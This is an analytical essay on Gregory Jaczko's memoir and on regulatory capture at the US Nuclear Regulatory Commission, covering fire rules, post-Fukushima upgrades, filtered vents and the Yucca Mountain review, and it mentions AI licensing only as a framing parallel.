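# Gregory Jaczko's "Confessions of a Rogue Nuclear Regulator" and the question of regulatory capture in AI licensing

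## Jaczko, the NRC and the argument of the book

*Confessions of a Rogue Nuclear Regulator* (2019) is a memoir by Gregory Jaczko, a physicist who chaired the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) from 2009 to 2012. The NRC licenses and inspects every commercial nuclear power plant in the country. Jaczko argues that the companies the NRC regulates gained too much control over it, and that after the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi accident in Japan, they and their allies blocked safety reforms he thought essential. Political scientists call it regulatory capture when a regulator's decisions come to serve the industry it oversees, or part of it, instead of the public. The same worry arises over AI licensing, which would legally require companies to get government permission before developing or releasing certain AI systems. A licensing agency would probably depend, as the NRC does, on a legislature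 for its money and on the companies it licensed for much of its technical information.

### From the Atomic Energy Commission to the NRC

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress created it in 1946 to run a government monopoly on atomic technology, mostly for weapons. In 1954 Congress let private companies into the field and made the AEC responsible for building weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards. In the NRC's official history, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) judge that these jobs proved incompatible within a single agency.

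Walker and Wellock's examples show how the AEC's promotion of nuclear power put pressure on its regulation of safety. In 1955 an AEC commissioner, Willard Libby, said he worried that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Soon afterwards the AEC gave a group of utilities a permit to build an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie, despite the reservations of its own panel of outside safety experts. In 1971 tests cast doubt on the emergency cooling systems that are supposed to stop a reactor core from melting. The AEC published interim standards before its task force had finished studying the problem, because it wanted to avoid licensing delays and public alarm. Yet Walker and Wellock also credit the AEC's regulatory staff with imposing many requirements over the industry's protests.

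Congress broke up the AEC in 1974, partly in response to critics who compared the arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74, President Nixon had also asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and, presumably, license them faster. Development went to a new Energy Research and Development Administration and regulation to the NRC, which opened in January 1975. The reform therefore answered two opposing complaints, that the regulator was too soft and that it was too slow.

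Five commissioners head the agency. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms, staggered so that one ends each year, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Each has one vote and the majority decides, according to the statute on govinfo. The president also picks the chairman, who speaks for the agency and runs it. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Carter (1980) strengthened that post so that the public could hold one person accountable for managing the staff while the full commission deliberated on policy, rules and individual cases. Carter's plan, printed in the U.S. Code, also put the chairman in charge of developing policy proposals for the commission to consider. The chairman controls spending too, though the NRC's rule on *The Commission* leaves revisions of the budget estimates to all five members.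 As chairman, Jaczko ran a staff of nearly 4,000 and a budget of more than $1 billion, but the other four commissioners could still outvote him.

Congress funds and oversees the NRC, so Jaczko thinks it has more control over the agency than the president does.

### What counts as capture

Scholars now commonly start from the definition of capture in Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Regulation is captured when it is repeatedly steered away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry "by the intent and action of the industry itself". The requirement of intent and action excludes cases where an industry benefits from a rule by luck, through a regulator's mistake, or because the rule is a good one.

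Carpenter and Moss expect anyone who alleges regulatory capture to define the public interest in a way that others could show to be wrong, and to show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's. The accuser must also show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Few accusations meet this standard. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, since the railroads could make use of the commission. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured their regulator, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that Olney expected them to.

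Capture comes in two forms. Lax capture, which Moss and Carpenter call "corrosive" in the *Conclusion* to the same volume, weakens rules or their enforcement. In entry-barrier capture, established firms favor strict rules because the rules keep competitors out. The economist Kip Viscusi offered an example of entry-barrier capture from the textile industry. Large firms that had already paid to meet a federal limit on cotton dust stopped asking for changes to it, presumably because the cost now deterred newcomers. Carpenter and Moss think this conclusion is too quick, since inertia or public support could also explain why the firms stopped asking. Moss and Carpenter believe lax capture is now probably the more common form, and it is the form Jaczko alleges.

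Moss and Carpenter also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Capture is weak if a regulation's net benefits, though reduced by capture, are still large enough to justify having it, and strong if they are not. They recommend scrapping or replacing a regime only when capture is strong, which they suspect is rare; they suspect most agencies suffer from weak capture. Jaczko's allegations about the NRC, even if all true, therefore don't establish whether the country would be better off without the agency.

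### Jaczko's route to the chairmanship

Jaczko finished a doctorate in theoretical particle physics in 1999 and moved to Washington on a congressional fellowship for scientists, which placed him in the office of Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat and persistent critic of nuclear plant safety. In March 2001 he began working for Harry Reid of Nevada, then the second-ranking Democrat in the Senate, who wanted a scientist to help him fight the proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain, outside Las Vegas. Two years later a seat opened on the NRC, and Reid asked him if he wanted it. Jaczko joined the commission in January 2005. President Obama made him chairman in May 2009, and he left in July 2012.

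Jaczko says he arrived at the NRC as a "nuclear power moderate", impressed by the technology but doubtful that companies could balance their duty to shareholders against public safety.

### How the industry gets its way, in Jaczko's account

The industry's influence starts before a commissioner takes office. Utilities can't run a plant without the NRC's approval, so they have good reason to want allies on the commission, and Jaczko writes that candidates who might put safety first "don't survive the Senate confirmation process". His example is his own nomination, which took two years. Senators friendly to the industry placed holds on it, which are objections that let a single senator stall a vote. Reid retaliated by blocking more than 300 other nominees. The last holdout was Pete Domenici, a New Mexico Republican and strong supporter of nuclear power, who told Jaczko he feared a "mouthpiece"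 for antinuclear groups. Reid persuaded President George W. Bush to appoint Jaczko while Congress was in recess, which avoided a vote but limited the appointment to eighteen months unless the Senate later confirmed him.

The story only partly supports the claim. The industry's allies did fight Jaczko's nomination, and a nominee without a patron like Reid would surely have lost, but Jaczko got the seat. As he partly concedes, his opponents also had reasons they could give in public. He had almost no record of his own, and his two employers had been antagonists of the industry for decades.

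Once commissioners are in place, Congress can still put pressure on the agency through its budget. Jaczko writes that in the mid-1990s Domenici told the NRC to be friendlier to the industry or lose money, and that people at headquarters still whisper about the "near-death experience". Von Hippel (2019), reviewing Jaczko's book in *The past and future of nuclear regulation*, reports that Domenici recalled in a 2004 memoir threatening to cut the NRC's funding by a third if he kept hearing complaints from the industry.

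The agency's papers date the crisis to 1998, later than Jaczko does. On June 3 of that year the NRC's chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson, warned in *Statement by the Chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Jackson, 1998) that a Senate proposal would eliminate more than 700 of the agency's 2,934 staff, over 500 of them from the oversight of power plants. She added that many of the criticisms in the Senate report were longstanding complaints of the industry. The bills that the two chambers then passed were far milder. In a letter to Domenici on July 29 (NRC, 1998), Jackson put the reduction at no less than $17.8 million from a request of $488.6 million, under 4 percent, and expected the Senate's version to eliminate about 170 posts. But she also reported that, in response to Congress's concerns, the NRC had cut back reactor inspection and oversight, curtailed some safety research and stopped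 its studies of operating experience with nuclear materials. On July 28 the NRC had met with the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's lobbying organization, to discuss how to measure plant performance. According to *Near Death*, a 2020 slide presentation by the agency's historian, Wellock, NEI proposed its own design for a new oversight system that same month.

This is the best-documented part of Jaczko's account. A senator acted on the industry's complaints, and the agency trimmed its inspections. It is less clear how much the threat shaped the NRC's later philosophy. Von Hippel, relying on Domenici's memoir, traces the NRC's cost–benefit test to the threat. The test compares the cost of a safety upgrade with the accident losses it would prevent, multiplied by their estimated probability. Walker and Wellock describe a longer history. By 1985 the NRC was already using estimates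 of accident probability to help judge whether proposed rules were worthwhile. In 1991 the commission told the staff to look into rules that specified a result and let plants choose how to achieve it. In 1995 it voted unanimously to use risk calculations more widely, partly to ease "unnecessary burdens" on plant owners. Domenici seems to have sped up a change that had already begun.

The industry had also been pushing for that change. In 1994 a consulting firm wrote in a report for NEI that the NRC's policies were a serious threat to nuclear energy. Some regulators partly agreed. Ivan Selin, who chaired the NRC when the report came out, suspected that the agency was imposing "more costs than justified by health and safety". If Selin was right, some of the loosening also served the public, which makes Carpenter and Moss's first requirement, a defensible account of the public interest, the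 hard one to meet.

In Jaczko's account, reactor makers, suppliers and utilities have different interests but lobby through NEI as one body. He writes that membership can cost a company a million dollars, and that the company recovers the money when NEI blocks or weakens a rule, because even a small change can save millions a year in operating costs, equipment and analysis. He claims that NEI "shapes every NRC regulation, guidance, and policy". NEI does some of this openly, through written comments on draft rules. Moss and Carpenter count this procedure among the defenses against capture because anyone can use it. The industry also does not always get the rules it wants. In 1991 the commission required every plant to have an adequate maintenance program, although the industry insisted that no rule was needed. In 1997 it made Westinghouse include an extra safety system in a new reactor design,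 even though the risk calculations showed that the design was safe enough without it.

In private meetings, Jaczko writes, he could see as many visitors from the industry in a single month as he saw from public interest groups in his seven and a half years on the commission. The number of visitors doesn't show what they obtained, and some imbalance is unavoidable because the companies know their plants better than anyone and a regulator needs that knowledge. But a commissioner who hears from the industry every week and from public interest groups a few times a year will find it hard to tell which of the industry's technical objections are sound.

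The last mechanism depends on the others. Jaczko explains that a representative of the NEI or a utility would visit middle managers on the staff first and the commissioners last. If a manager had unwelcome news, the visitor could raise it with a friendly commissioner, who would make sure something was done. Commissioners are supposed to set policy by voting, only the chairman may direct the staff, and the staff were repeatedly told not to take orders from individual commissioners or from executives. Jaczko says he still saw commissioners intervene this way "all the time". Having five bosses giving instructions often led to paralysis, which suited anyone hoping to prevent a new rule. Staff who wanted senior posts also had to get to know the companies well, "arguably too closely". That resembles what James Kwak, in Carpenter and Moss's volume, calls cultural capture, in which officials absorb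 an industry's outlook until they sincerely believe that helping it serves the public.

Jaczko is nearly the only witness to this mechanism, and he has a personal stake in the account. His fellow commissioners accused him of berating staff, and von Hippel notes that he defended himself partly by saying he thought those employees were giving in to pro-industry commissioners. In his opening chapter, he doesn't name any rule that failed this way. Testing the claim requires looking at particular decisions, and the book's main candidates are the NRC's fire rules and the safety upgrades the agency considered after Fukushima.

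### A captured agency and a "failed technology"

Jaczko also concludes from his career that nuclear power is "a failed technology", as he writes in the book's prologue. The *Publishers Weekly* review quoted that line and his verdict that nuclear power is "more hazardous than it is worth", but disliked the book's "shrill, defensive tone".

This conclusion rests more on engineering than on politics. Designers guard against failure by duplicating equipment, so that a second pump takes over when the first one stops. Jaczko objects that a single event can disable both pumps, and that nobody can list every such event in advance. He concludes that accidents will happen, though no one can say when. If this argument is sound, it holds however independent the regulator is. But it must also show that the harm from accidents outweighs the benefit of the electricity, or that other ways of generating it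 do less harm.

The capture argument could be right even if good rules would make the technology acceptably safe. Industry control of the regulator would then matter all the more, because good rules were available. Jaczko links capture to the technology's danger when he predicts catastrophe "because the industry relies too much on controlling its own regulation". But if the danger comes from bad regulation, that is a reason to repair the regulator first, and to give up on the technology only if the repair fails.

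Others who distrusted the NRC have drawn only the first conclusion. David Lochbaum, a safety engineer who spent more than seventeen years in the nuclear industry before joining the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, testified in 2001 that the country had never had a consistently effective nuclear regulator. He opposed expanding nuclear power until the country had one. Von Hippel, who thinks the NRC's cost–benefit analyses are skewed in the industry's favor, ends his review by suggesting that Congress examine how the agency regulates, but he does not call for closing the plants.

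## Fire rules and the upgrades after Fukushima

### Browns Ferry and the rules of 1980

On March 22, 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cables. The fire burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, over 600 of them important to safety, according to *Nuclear Safety* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It impaired the reactor's cooling systems and kept operators from monitoring the reactor normally. A single fire can disable both a safety system and its backup if their cables run through the same room.

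In November 1980 the NRC issued fire rules for plants that were running before 1979, and it put similar conditions in the licenses of newer ones. Each plant had to protect at least one complete set of the cables and equipment that shut the reactor down. Where two sets shared an area, the plant had three options. It could keep them more than 20 feet apart, with nothing flammable in between and with fire detectors and automatic sprinklers in the area. It could protect one set with a barrier that could withstand fire for three hours. Or it could use a one-hour barrier if the area also had detectors and sprinklers.

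Jaczko charges that these standards then went "unenforced for decades". He concedes that they were hard to meet in old buildings, since two machines can't be 20 feet apart in a room 15 feet wide. The utility Connecticut Light and Power challenged the rules in court. According to StudyBuddy Pro's case summary, it argued that the NRC had given inadequate notice, offered no technical justification and broken its own regulations on new requirements for existing plants. Energy Skeptic's *Book review of Jaczko's "Confessions of a rogue nuclear regulator"* reproduces a passage in which Jaczko writes that the courts upheld the rules "after years of debate", and only because the NRC promised to allow exemptions. But Casebriefs' *Connecticut Light and Power Co. v. NRC* dates the decision to March 16, 1982, only sixteen months after the NRC published the rules.

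### Exemptions and workarounds

By 2001 the NRC had granted more than 900 exemptions, roughly nine for each of the 104 reactors in the country. To get one, a plant had to show that its other protections were as safe as those in the rules. Many exemptions let a plant rely on "operator manual actions", in which a worker leaves the control room during a fire, for example to stop a malfunctioning pump by hand. GAO found that 15 exemptions at one site covered 584 such actions. Jaczko says that some plants had hundreds of exemptions, many of which the NRC never reviewed, but he may have been counting manual actions.

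Jaczko is right that the NRC had not reviewed everything. When it began regular fire inspections in 2000, inspectors found plants using manual actions that the agency had never approved in writing. Some operators said NRC officials had approved them verbally. Others had copied actions that the NRC had allowed elsewhere. NRC officials told GAO that inspectors may have let the unapproved actions pass because they thought them safe, though the agency's position was that such actions broke the rules. Plants also prolonged temporary measures. One used fire watches, in which employees patrol for signs of fire, for more than five years instead of replacing faulty seals.

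In 2005 the NRC proposed to legalize feasible and reliable manual actions if plants had automatic detectors and sprinklers in the area. Industry officials objected that the sprinklers would cost a lot without clearly improving safety. One plant estimated that this and other proposed rules would cost up to $12 million for a single reactor. The NRC withdrew the proposal in March 2006, partly because of these objections. The industry had blocked a safety condition, which fits Jaczko's account. But the withdrawal also left the unapproved actions illegal, and three months later the NRC told plants to get exemptions for them or modify their equipment by March 2009.

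In the agency's defense, none of the 125 fires that plants reported from 1995 through 2007 threatened a reactor's ability to shut down safely. That record is somewhat reassuring about ordinary fires, but much less so about the rare fires the rules were written for, which disable several safety systems at once.

### The voluntary standard

Since 2004 plants have been able to follow a standard from the National Fire Protection Association instead of the 1980 rules. Under this standard, a plant calculates where a fire would be most likely to cause a reactor accident and concentrates its protection there. The NRC had worked on the new approach with the association and, through NEI, with the industry. Jaczko complains that companies then resisted standards they had helped to write, because the necessary modeling and upgrades would cost tens of millions of dollars per plant. He argues that companies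 are drawn to a voluntary standard only when it saves them money.

GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012) partly supports Jaczko's account. Every operator the auditors contacted that had stayed with the old rules gave cost as a reason. Yet 47 of the 104 reactors had switched to the new standard or planned to, and some plants made substantial changes. One was building a separate facility for shutting down its reactors if fire disabled the main circuits. The NRC had considered making the standard compulsory but decided against it, because it regarded plants that met the 1980 rules, including those with exemptions, as safe already and doubted that it could show enough extra benefit to justify a new requirement.

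To encourage plants to switch, the NRC offered enforcement discretion. While a plant prepared its application, the agency would not automatically penalize the fire-safety breaches it found. The NRC's *Interim Enforcement Policy for Certain Fire Protection Issues* (2011) records that the agency introduced this policy in June 2004, moved the deadline in January 2005, lengthened the grace period from two years to three in 2006 and granted more time in 2008. Jaczko voted against the 2008 extension, objecting in *Commissioner Jaczko's Comments on COMSECY-08-0022* that the commission had already extended the policy twice.

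When Jaczko became chairman in May 2009, 34 years after the Browns Ferry fire, it was hard to say how well plants complied with the fire rules. GAO had found in 2008 that the NRC kept no central record of exemptions, manual actions or long-running temporary measures. Nearly half the reactors were moving to the new standard, but it took until late 2010 for both pilot plants to complete the switch. Industry tests had shown in 2001 that a fire could cause several short circuits at once and make safety equipment malfunction, but the NRC had set no deadline for dealing with this danger. Under Jaczko, it set a deadline of November 2012 for the plants that had kept the old rules.

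In June 2011, three months after Fukushima, the commission extended enforcement discretion again. The Office of Senator Markey (2011), Jaczko's first employer in Washington and not a neutral source, lists the vote as 4–1, with Jaczko dissenting. According to the list, some plants could now go more than eight years without identifying their fire-safety deficiencies and taking steps to reduce the danger. IFSEC Insider's *Nuclear regulator's fire safety enforcement policy 'unacceptable'* (2011) reported that Jaczko publicly called the policy "unacceptable".

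However, it was the staff who recommended the extension. They had warned that they lacked the resources to review many applications at once, and the commission approved their proposal to let plants submit them in stages, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2011). A shortage of reviewers can make a regulator as lenient as capture can, and the fire record has plenty of evidence for both explanations.

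### Fukushima and the Vogtle dissent

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. Jaczko advised US citizens in Japan to leave the area within 80 kilometers of the plant, while Japan's government ordered evacuations out to between 20 and 50 kilometers. According to von Hippel, the book defends this advice and other decisions that Jaczko's industry critics attacked. The advice required nothing of any American company, so it is weak evidence about capture, but it suggests that Jaczko was more willing than others to act on a pessimistic scenario.

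He took the same view of what American plants should do. In July 2011 a task force of NRC experts recommended a set of safety upgrades and urged the commission to treat them as necessary for "adequate protection" of the public. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Regulation in the United States* (2023), the NRC can order a change to an existing reactor if it is necessary for adequate protection or if a comparison of costs and benefits justifies it, so a measure that counts as adequate protection doesn't have to pass a cost–benefit test. In December 2011 the other four commissioners said it was premature to give every upgrade that status, while Jaczko supported the task force's recommendation.

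The disagreement became public on February 9, 2012, when the commission voted 4–1 to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Jaczko dissented because the license did not require the owner to make the post-Fukushima upgrades. The vote is weak evidence of capture. Jaczko noted in *Chairman Jaczko's Comments on SECY-12-0069* (2012) that the NRC had been reviewing the application for several years before the accident. The commission also had other ways to impose the upgrades later.

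The NRC used one of them in March 2012, when it issued three orders. One required plants to prepare to keep reactors cool after an extreme event, and another required better instruments in the pools that hold spent fuel. The third applied to 31 reactors of roughly the Fukushima type, which have Mark I or Mark II containments (the sealed structures around the reactor). They needed reliable "hardened" vents to release pressure before the containment failed. Commissioner Kristine Svinicki rejected the adequate-protection label for all three orders, and William Magwood rejected it for two, but only the fuel pool order ended up on a different legal basis. While Jaczko was still chairman, then, the commission adopted much of what he wanted. After he left, two decisions took back or refused important parts of the program.

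### Filtered vents

A vent protects the containment by releasing gas, which is radioactive if the fuel has melted. A filtered vent removes most of the radioactive material first. European regulators began to require such filters after Three Mile Island, but American and Japanese regulators did not. Von Hippel writes that unfiltered gas from three Fukushima containments contaminated land and forced about 100,000 people to relocate long-term.

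In November 2012 the NRC staff recommended that all 31 reactors install filters. The staff admitted that the costs exceeded the benefits it could quantify, but argued that unquantified factors justified the filters. NEI wrote to the new chairman, Allison Macfarlane, about filters in January 2013, and an NRC memo shows that the commission asked the staff to respond to the letter and to an industry study. On March 19 the commission ordered vents that would work even after fuel had melted. It put off the filters and told the staff to study them for a possible rule by 2017.

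The NRC's announcement gives no vote count, and critics' accounts differ. *NRC Commissioners Vote Down Their Staff Recommendation*, a release from the antinuclear campaign group Beyond Nuclear, reports a 4–1 vote against an immediate order. Three of the four in the majority wanted to pursue filters through slower rulemaking, and Svinicki opposed an order. Common Dreams' version of the release, *Nuclear Regulator Majority Vote Disregards Agency Staff Safety Recommendation* (2013), gives the vote as 3–2. Both versions say that only Macfarlane supported an order. NEI praised the delay, according to ENR's *NRC Moves on a Post-Fukushima Recommendation*.

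Svinicki had argued a year earlier that a filter would be useful only after so many failures that an American reactor would never need one. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *To Filter or Not to Filter, That is the Question* replied that the same failures must happen before a plant needs any vent, and she had voted for vents. That objection was not quite fair in 2012, because under the first order the vents were mainly for preventing fuel from melting, and a filter helps only after it has melted. The objection was stronger in 2013, when the commission required vents to work during a meltdown.

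Two years later the staff changed its mind about filters. The NRC's *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction* (2015) reported that a long power failure was less likely to melt the fuel than the staff had estimated in 2012. It also found that pumping in water from outside would prevent many containment failures without a filter, and that in some accidents the radioactive material would bypass the filter. Plants were already planning to add the water connections to comply with the 2013 order, so the staff proposed to make the connections a permanent requirement and drop the filters. In August 2015 the commission decided not even to seek public comment on filters. The vote was 3–1, with Jeff Baran dissenting, according to a statement by Markey that the citizens' group TMIA reposted as *Markey* (2015).

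### How the cost–benefit test works

Von Hippel, who served on a National Academy of Sciences committee on the lessons of Fukushima, thinks the NRC's numbers were wrong. He writes that for the filter decision, the staff assumed a Fukushima-scale release in the United States would cause an average of $2 billion in off-site damage. By December 2016, Japan's official estimate for decontamination and compensation was ¥13.5 trillion, or about $125 billion.

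A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the chance of a severe accident is 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year, the plant will run for 20 more years, a filter would prevent all of the off-site damage, and future losses count as much as present ones. These numbers are illustrative and are not the NRC's. The chance of an accident over the 20 years is about 1 in 5,000, and the expected benefit of the filter is that chance multiplied by the damage:

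| Assumed off-site damage | Expected benefit per reactor | Cost of a filter |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $0.4 million | $15–20 million |
| $125 billion | $25 million | $15–20 million |

The filter costs about 40 times what it is worth under the low damage estimate but pays for itself under the high one. It breaks even at damage of $75 billion to $100 billion.

Even the high figure does not prove von Hippel right. If the accident is half as likely, or the filter stops only half the damage, the benefit falls to $12.5 million and the filter again fails the cost-benefit test. Fukushima's $125 billion also covered releases from three reactors, each of which would have needed its own filter. Dividing the original $25 million benefit by three leaves about $8 million per filter. Still, the result at $125 billion depends on the other numbers, whereas no reasonable choice of them could justify the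 filter at $2 billion.

Before the staff compared costs, filters also had to pass a test of whether they would improve safety substantially. The staff measured safety by the risk that a person living near the plant would die, either soon after the accident or later of cancer. Even without filters, that cancer risk was already less than a tenth of the NRC's limit. But people survive a nuclear accident largely by evacuating, and the test gave no weight at this stage to the land and homes they leave behind. The staff's analysis found that filters would reduce the area of uninhabitable land and the number of people displaced. The analysis also excluded sabotage and terrorism. The staff noted that most countries required filters at most of their plants because filters would reduce the harm from a severe accident, without discounting that benefit for the accident's low probability.

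### The 2019 rule on extreme events

The second reversal concerned floods and earthquakes. After the March 2012 order, plants bought portable pumps, generators and hoses to cool a reactor if an extreme event knocked out the permanent equipment. The NRC also had them recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards with modern methods, because many of the old estimates dated from when the plants were built. The staff's draft rule of December 2016 would have required plants to protect the portable equipment against the updated hazards.

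On January 24, 2019, the commission adopted the rule without that requirement. The vote was 3–2, according to Exchange Monitor's *Dem Senators Want Answers NRC Post-Fukushima Safety Rule*. Svinicki, who was by then chairman, voted in the majority with Annie Caputo and David Wright, while Baran and Stephen Burns dissented. The majority also removed requirements for drills and some requirements for training, leaving these to the agency's guidance.

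The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2019) gives the majority's reasons. The majority held that the 2012 orders already gave adequate protection and that no new information had changed that. It saw no basis for concluding that writing staffing, training and drills into the rule would make plants substantially safer. The NRC was already reviewing the new flood and earthquake hazards plant by plant and could order changes wherever it found a need.

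Baran called this a "complete U-turn" in a letter to two senators (NRC, 2019). He wrote that the commission had repeatedly and unanimously found that standards based on the updated hazards were necessary for adequate protection. He also argued that the power to order changes at one plant was never meant to replace a rule for all of them. His argument is stronger than the majority's, because the majority did not explain why the commission's earlier findings had been wrong. But the charge of capture is harder to prove because Baran also said that nobody, including NEI, had asked him to remove the requirement. NEI's representatives had talked to him only about how and when it would take effect.

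### Capture or honest disagreement

In his review, von Hippel reports that American utilities would spend an average of $40 million per reactor on post-Fukushima upgrades, compared with about $210 million in France and $640 million in Japan. He blames the American industry's poor finances, which he thinks made it refuse any costly investment in safety.

The NRC's defenders answer that plants differ in design and face different hazards, so equal spending would make little sense. They also note that American plants already had some equipment for extreme accidents, because the NRC required them to be able to add cooling water after a fire or explosion destroyed a large part of the site. The plants later added the portable pumps and stronger vents, and each addition left less for a filter to achieve. The NRC also has a legal duty to justify the cost of new requirements once protection is adequate.

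The first two answers explain part of the gap, though nobody in this dispute has shown how much. The legal answer is weaker than it sounds, because the duty comes from the NRC's own regulations, which the commission can amend, and the commission decides what adequate protection means. It used that discretion to issue two expensive orders in 2012, and again in 2019 to drop a requirement it had previously thought necessary.

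People who disagree honestly about risk should sometimes overestimate it and sometimes underestimate it. Von Hippel's examples, the low damage figure and the zero probability of a terrorist attack, both make upgrades look less worthwhile. But plant operators complained to GAO that the NRC's fire guidance exaggerated the risk and could make them spend millions on needless changes. If independent experts reworked a sample of the agency's analyses and found that the errors nearly always favored the industry, honest disagreement would be an unlikely explanation.

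The staff abandoned filters after 13 public meetings with industry representatives, and its new estimate of earthquake risk relied on figures the industry had produced. Neither is suspicious by itself, since the plants' owners have the data. But outsiders could check whether the figures were sound, and internal records could show whether the staff changed its assumptions because of new evidence or because commissioners and companies wanted a different answer. Jaczko's memoir doesn't include such records for the filter decision, which came after he had left.

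Showing capture in the 2019 rule requires a different kind of evidence. For Carpenter and Moss, capture requires intent and action by the industry, and Baran's letter suggests there was no lobbying for this particular change. The majority may have believed in lighter regulation. But if utilities help choose the commissioners, as Jaczko says they do, they don't need to lobby for each decision afterwards. Evidence of capture would then have to come from who promoted the three members of the majority for their seats, and what those supporters expected from them.

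## Yucca Mountain, Jaczko's resignation and White House control since 2025

Jaczko's book is about an industry that controls its regulator, but his chairmanship raises the possibility that politicians can control a regulator too. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain as the country's only candidate site for permanent storage of high-level nuclear waste. Von Hippel points out that Reid was then a junior senator with little clout. Twenty years later Reid was majority leader, and Obama, campaigning in the Nevada primary, promised to end the licensing of the site. Jaczko had been Reid's adviser, and as NRC chairman he stopped the agency's review of the site.

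### How the Yucca review ended

The Department of Energy (DOE) applied for permission to build the repository in June 2008, and the law gave the NRC three years to decide. In March 2010, under President Obama, DOE asked to withdraw the application. GAO reported that DOE called the site unworkable but cited no technical or safety problem. In June an NRC licensing board refused the request. The board held that Congress had ordered both agencies to finish the process, so only Congress could stop it, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC chairman cleared on Yucca Mountain decision*.

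The five commissioners took up the board's ruling that August. One abstained. Jaczko voted late that month, withdrew his vote within a week and voted again on October 29. The commission's procedures call for votes within ten business days, but the commission still had not issued a decision by June 2011. By custom it waited until every commissioner agreed to the final order, so a case could remain undecided indefinitely.

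Meanwhile, Jaczko used the budget to stop the technical review. Congress had not passed a 2011 budget, and on September 30, 2010, it told agencies to continue their 2010 projects at 2010 spending levels. Four days later NRC managers, on instructions from Jaczko's office, told the staff to follow the agency's unapproved 2011 budget request, which provided for the "orderly closure" of the Yucca work. Jaczko then ordered the staff to stop writing their safety evaluation, which would have given their findings on the repository's design.

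### The inspector general's report of June 2011

The NRC's inspector general, Hubert Bell, spent seven months investigating and interviewed 39 people under oath. He presented his findings at a hearing on June 14, 2011, which the House Energy and Commerce Committee published as *The NRC Inspector General Report on the NRC Chairman's Unilateral Decision* (2012). Bell did not find that Jaczko had acted illegally. The NRC's general counsel had supported the decision, and it was consistent with the chairman's power over spending and with White House budget guidance.

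But Bell also found that Jaczko had not been forthcoming with the other commissioners. He had "strategically" given three of them different amounts of information about his plan to stop the safety evaluation, and had not spoken to Svinicki at all. Magwood recalled Jaczko assuring him that the program would not end abruptly. Another commissioner, William Ostendorff, learned on October 1 that the staff would begin closing the review, and told Jaczko this was wrong. But according to Bell's deputy, Ostendorff thought the staff would finish the safety evaluation. Jaczko still told senior staff that his colleagues agreed with the plan.

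Bell's answers at the hearing were hard to reconcile. He told a Democrat that Jaczko had done nothing illegal, but he told the Republican chairman that ending the review was a policy matter, that policy belonged to the whole commission, and that treating the decision as administrative was inconsistent with the law on how the NRC makes policy. News coverage was also divided. World Nuclear News described Jaczko as "cleared", while the headline of Government Executive's *IG report criticizes NRC chairman over Yucca Mountain decision process* (2011) stressed the criticism. In *Statement of NRC Chairman Gregory B. Jaczko*, Jaczko claimed that the report reaffirmed the legality of his actions, but he did not mention its comments on his candor. Associated Press' *NRC chief in hot seat for scrapping work on dump* (2011) noted that some of the harshest criticism came from the agency's own scientists.

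In August 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the NRC to resume the review, because the agency still had money for it and Congress had not repealed the law. The ruling concerned the NRC's continuing refusal to do the work, not Jaczko's 2010 instructions, but it weakens his claim that he was simply managing a budget. His best defense is that he correctly predicted the money would run out. Congress later provided $10 million to close down the review, and Bell agreed that shrinking funds had contributed to the decision.

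Bell found no sign that Obama had contacted Jaczko about Yucca. That doesn't rule out political influence, because an appointee who already shares his patron's goal doesn't need to be told to pursue it. Jaczko makes much the same argument about commissioners who owe their seats to the industry's allies.

The episode also counts against the book's broader claim about industry control. Customers of nuclear utilities had been paying for a repository since 1983, and the utilities were suing the government for failing to take their waste. Most of the commissioners did not think the conditions for closing the review had been met. On October 6, 2010, one of them proposed ordering the staff to continue the review, but the proposal failed because two commissioners declined to vote. If the industry had firmly controlled the commission, the proposal should have passed.

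### The commissioners' letter and the hearing

On October 13, 2011, the other four commissioners, Democrats George Apostolakis and Magwood and Republicans Svinicki and Ostendorff, complained about Jaczko in a letter to Obama's chief of staff, William Daley (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2011). They accused him of bullying senior staff, ordering them to withhold or change advice meant for the commission, and ignoring the majority's will. They also said he had tried to intimidate the agency's independent safety advisers to keep them from reviewing parts of its work on Fukushima.

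In an attached memo to Jaczko, they said he had stormed out of a planning meeting while a colleague was speaking and had yelled at commissioners on the phone. They also objected that he had made the NRC's top career manager withdraw a paper about the Fukushima task force's recommendations. They believed he wanted to remove this manager for refusing to present Jaczko's views as the staff's.

Daley urged the five commissioners to find a mediator they all trusted, according to Beyond Nuclear's *White House urges NRC Commissioners to resolve differences* (2011). On December 14 they testified before the House Oversight Committee. Magwood described the experiences of three women on the staff. One was angry with herself for crying in front of male colleagues. Another could not stop shaking and sat with her supervisor until she was calm enough to drive home. Jaczko blamed the agency's troubles on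 other people's "lack of understanding". The Republican-controlled House Oversight Committee (2011) stressed in its own report that Congress and the White House had rejected having a single administrator run the NRC.

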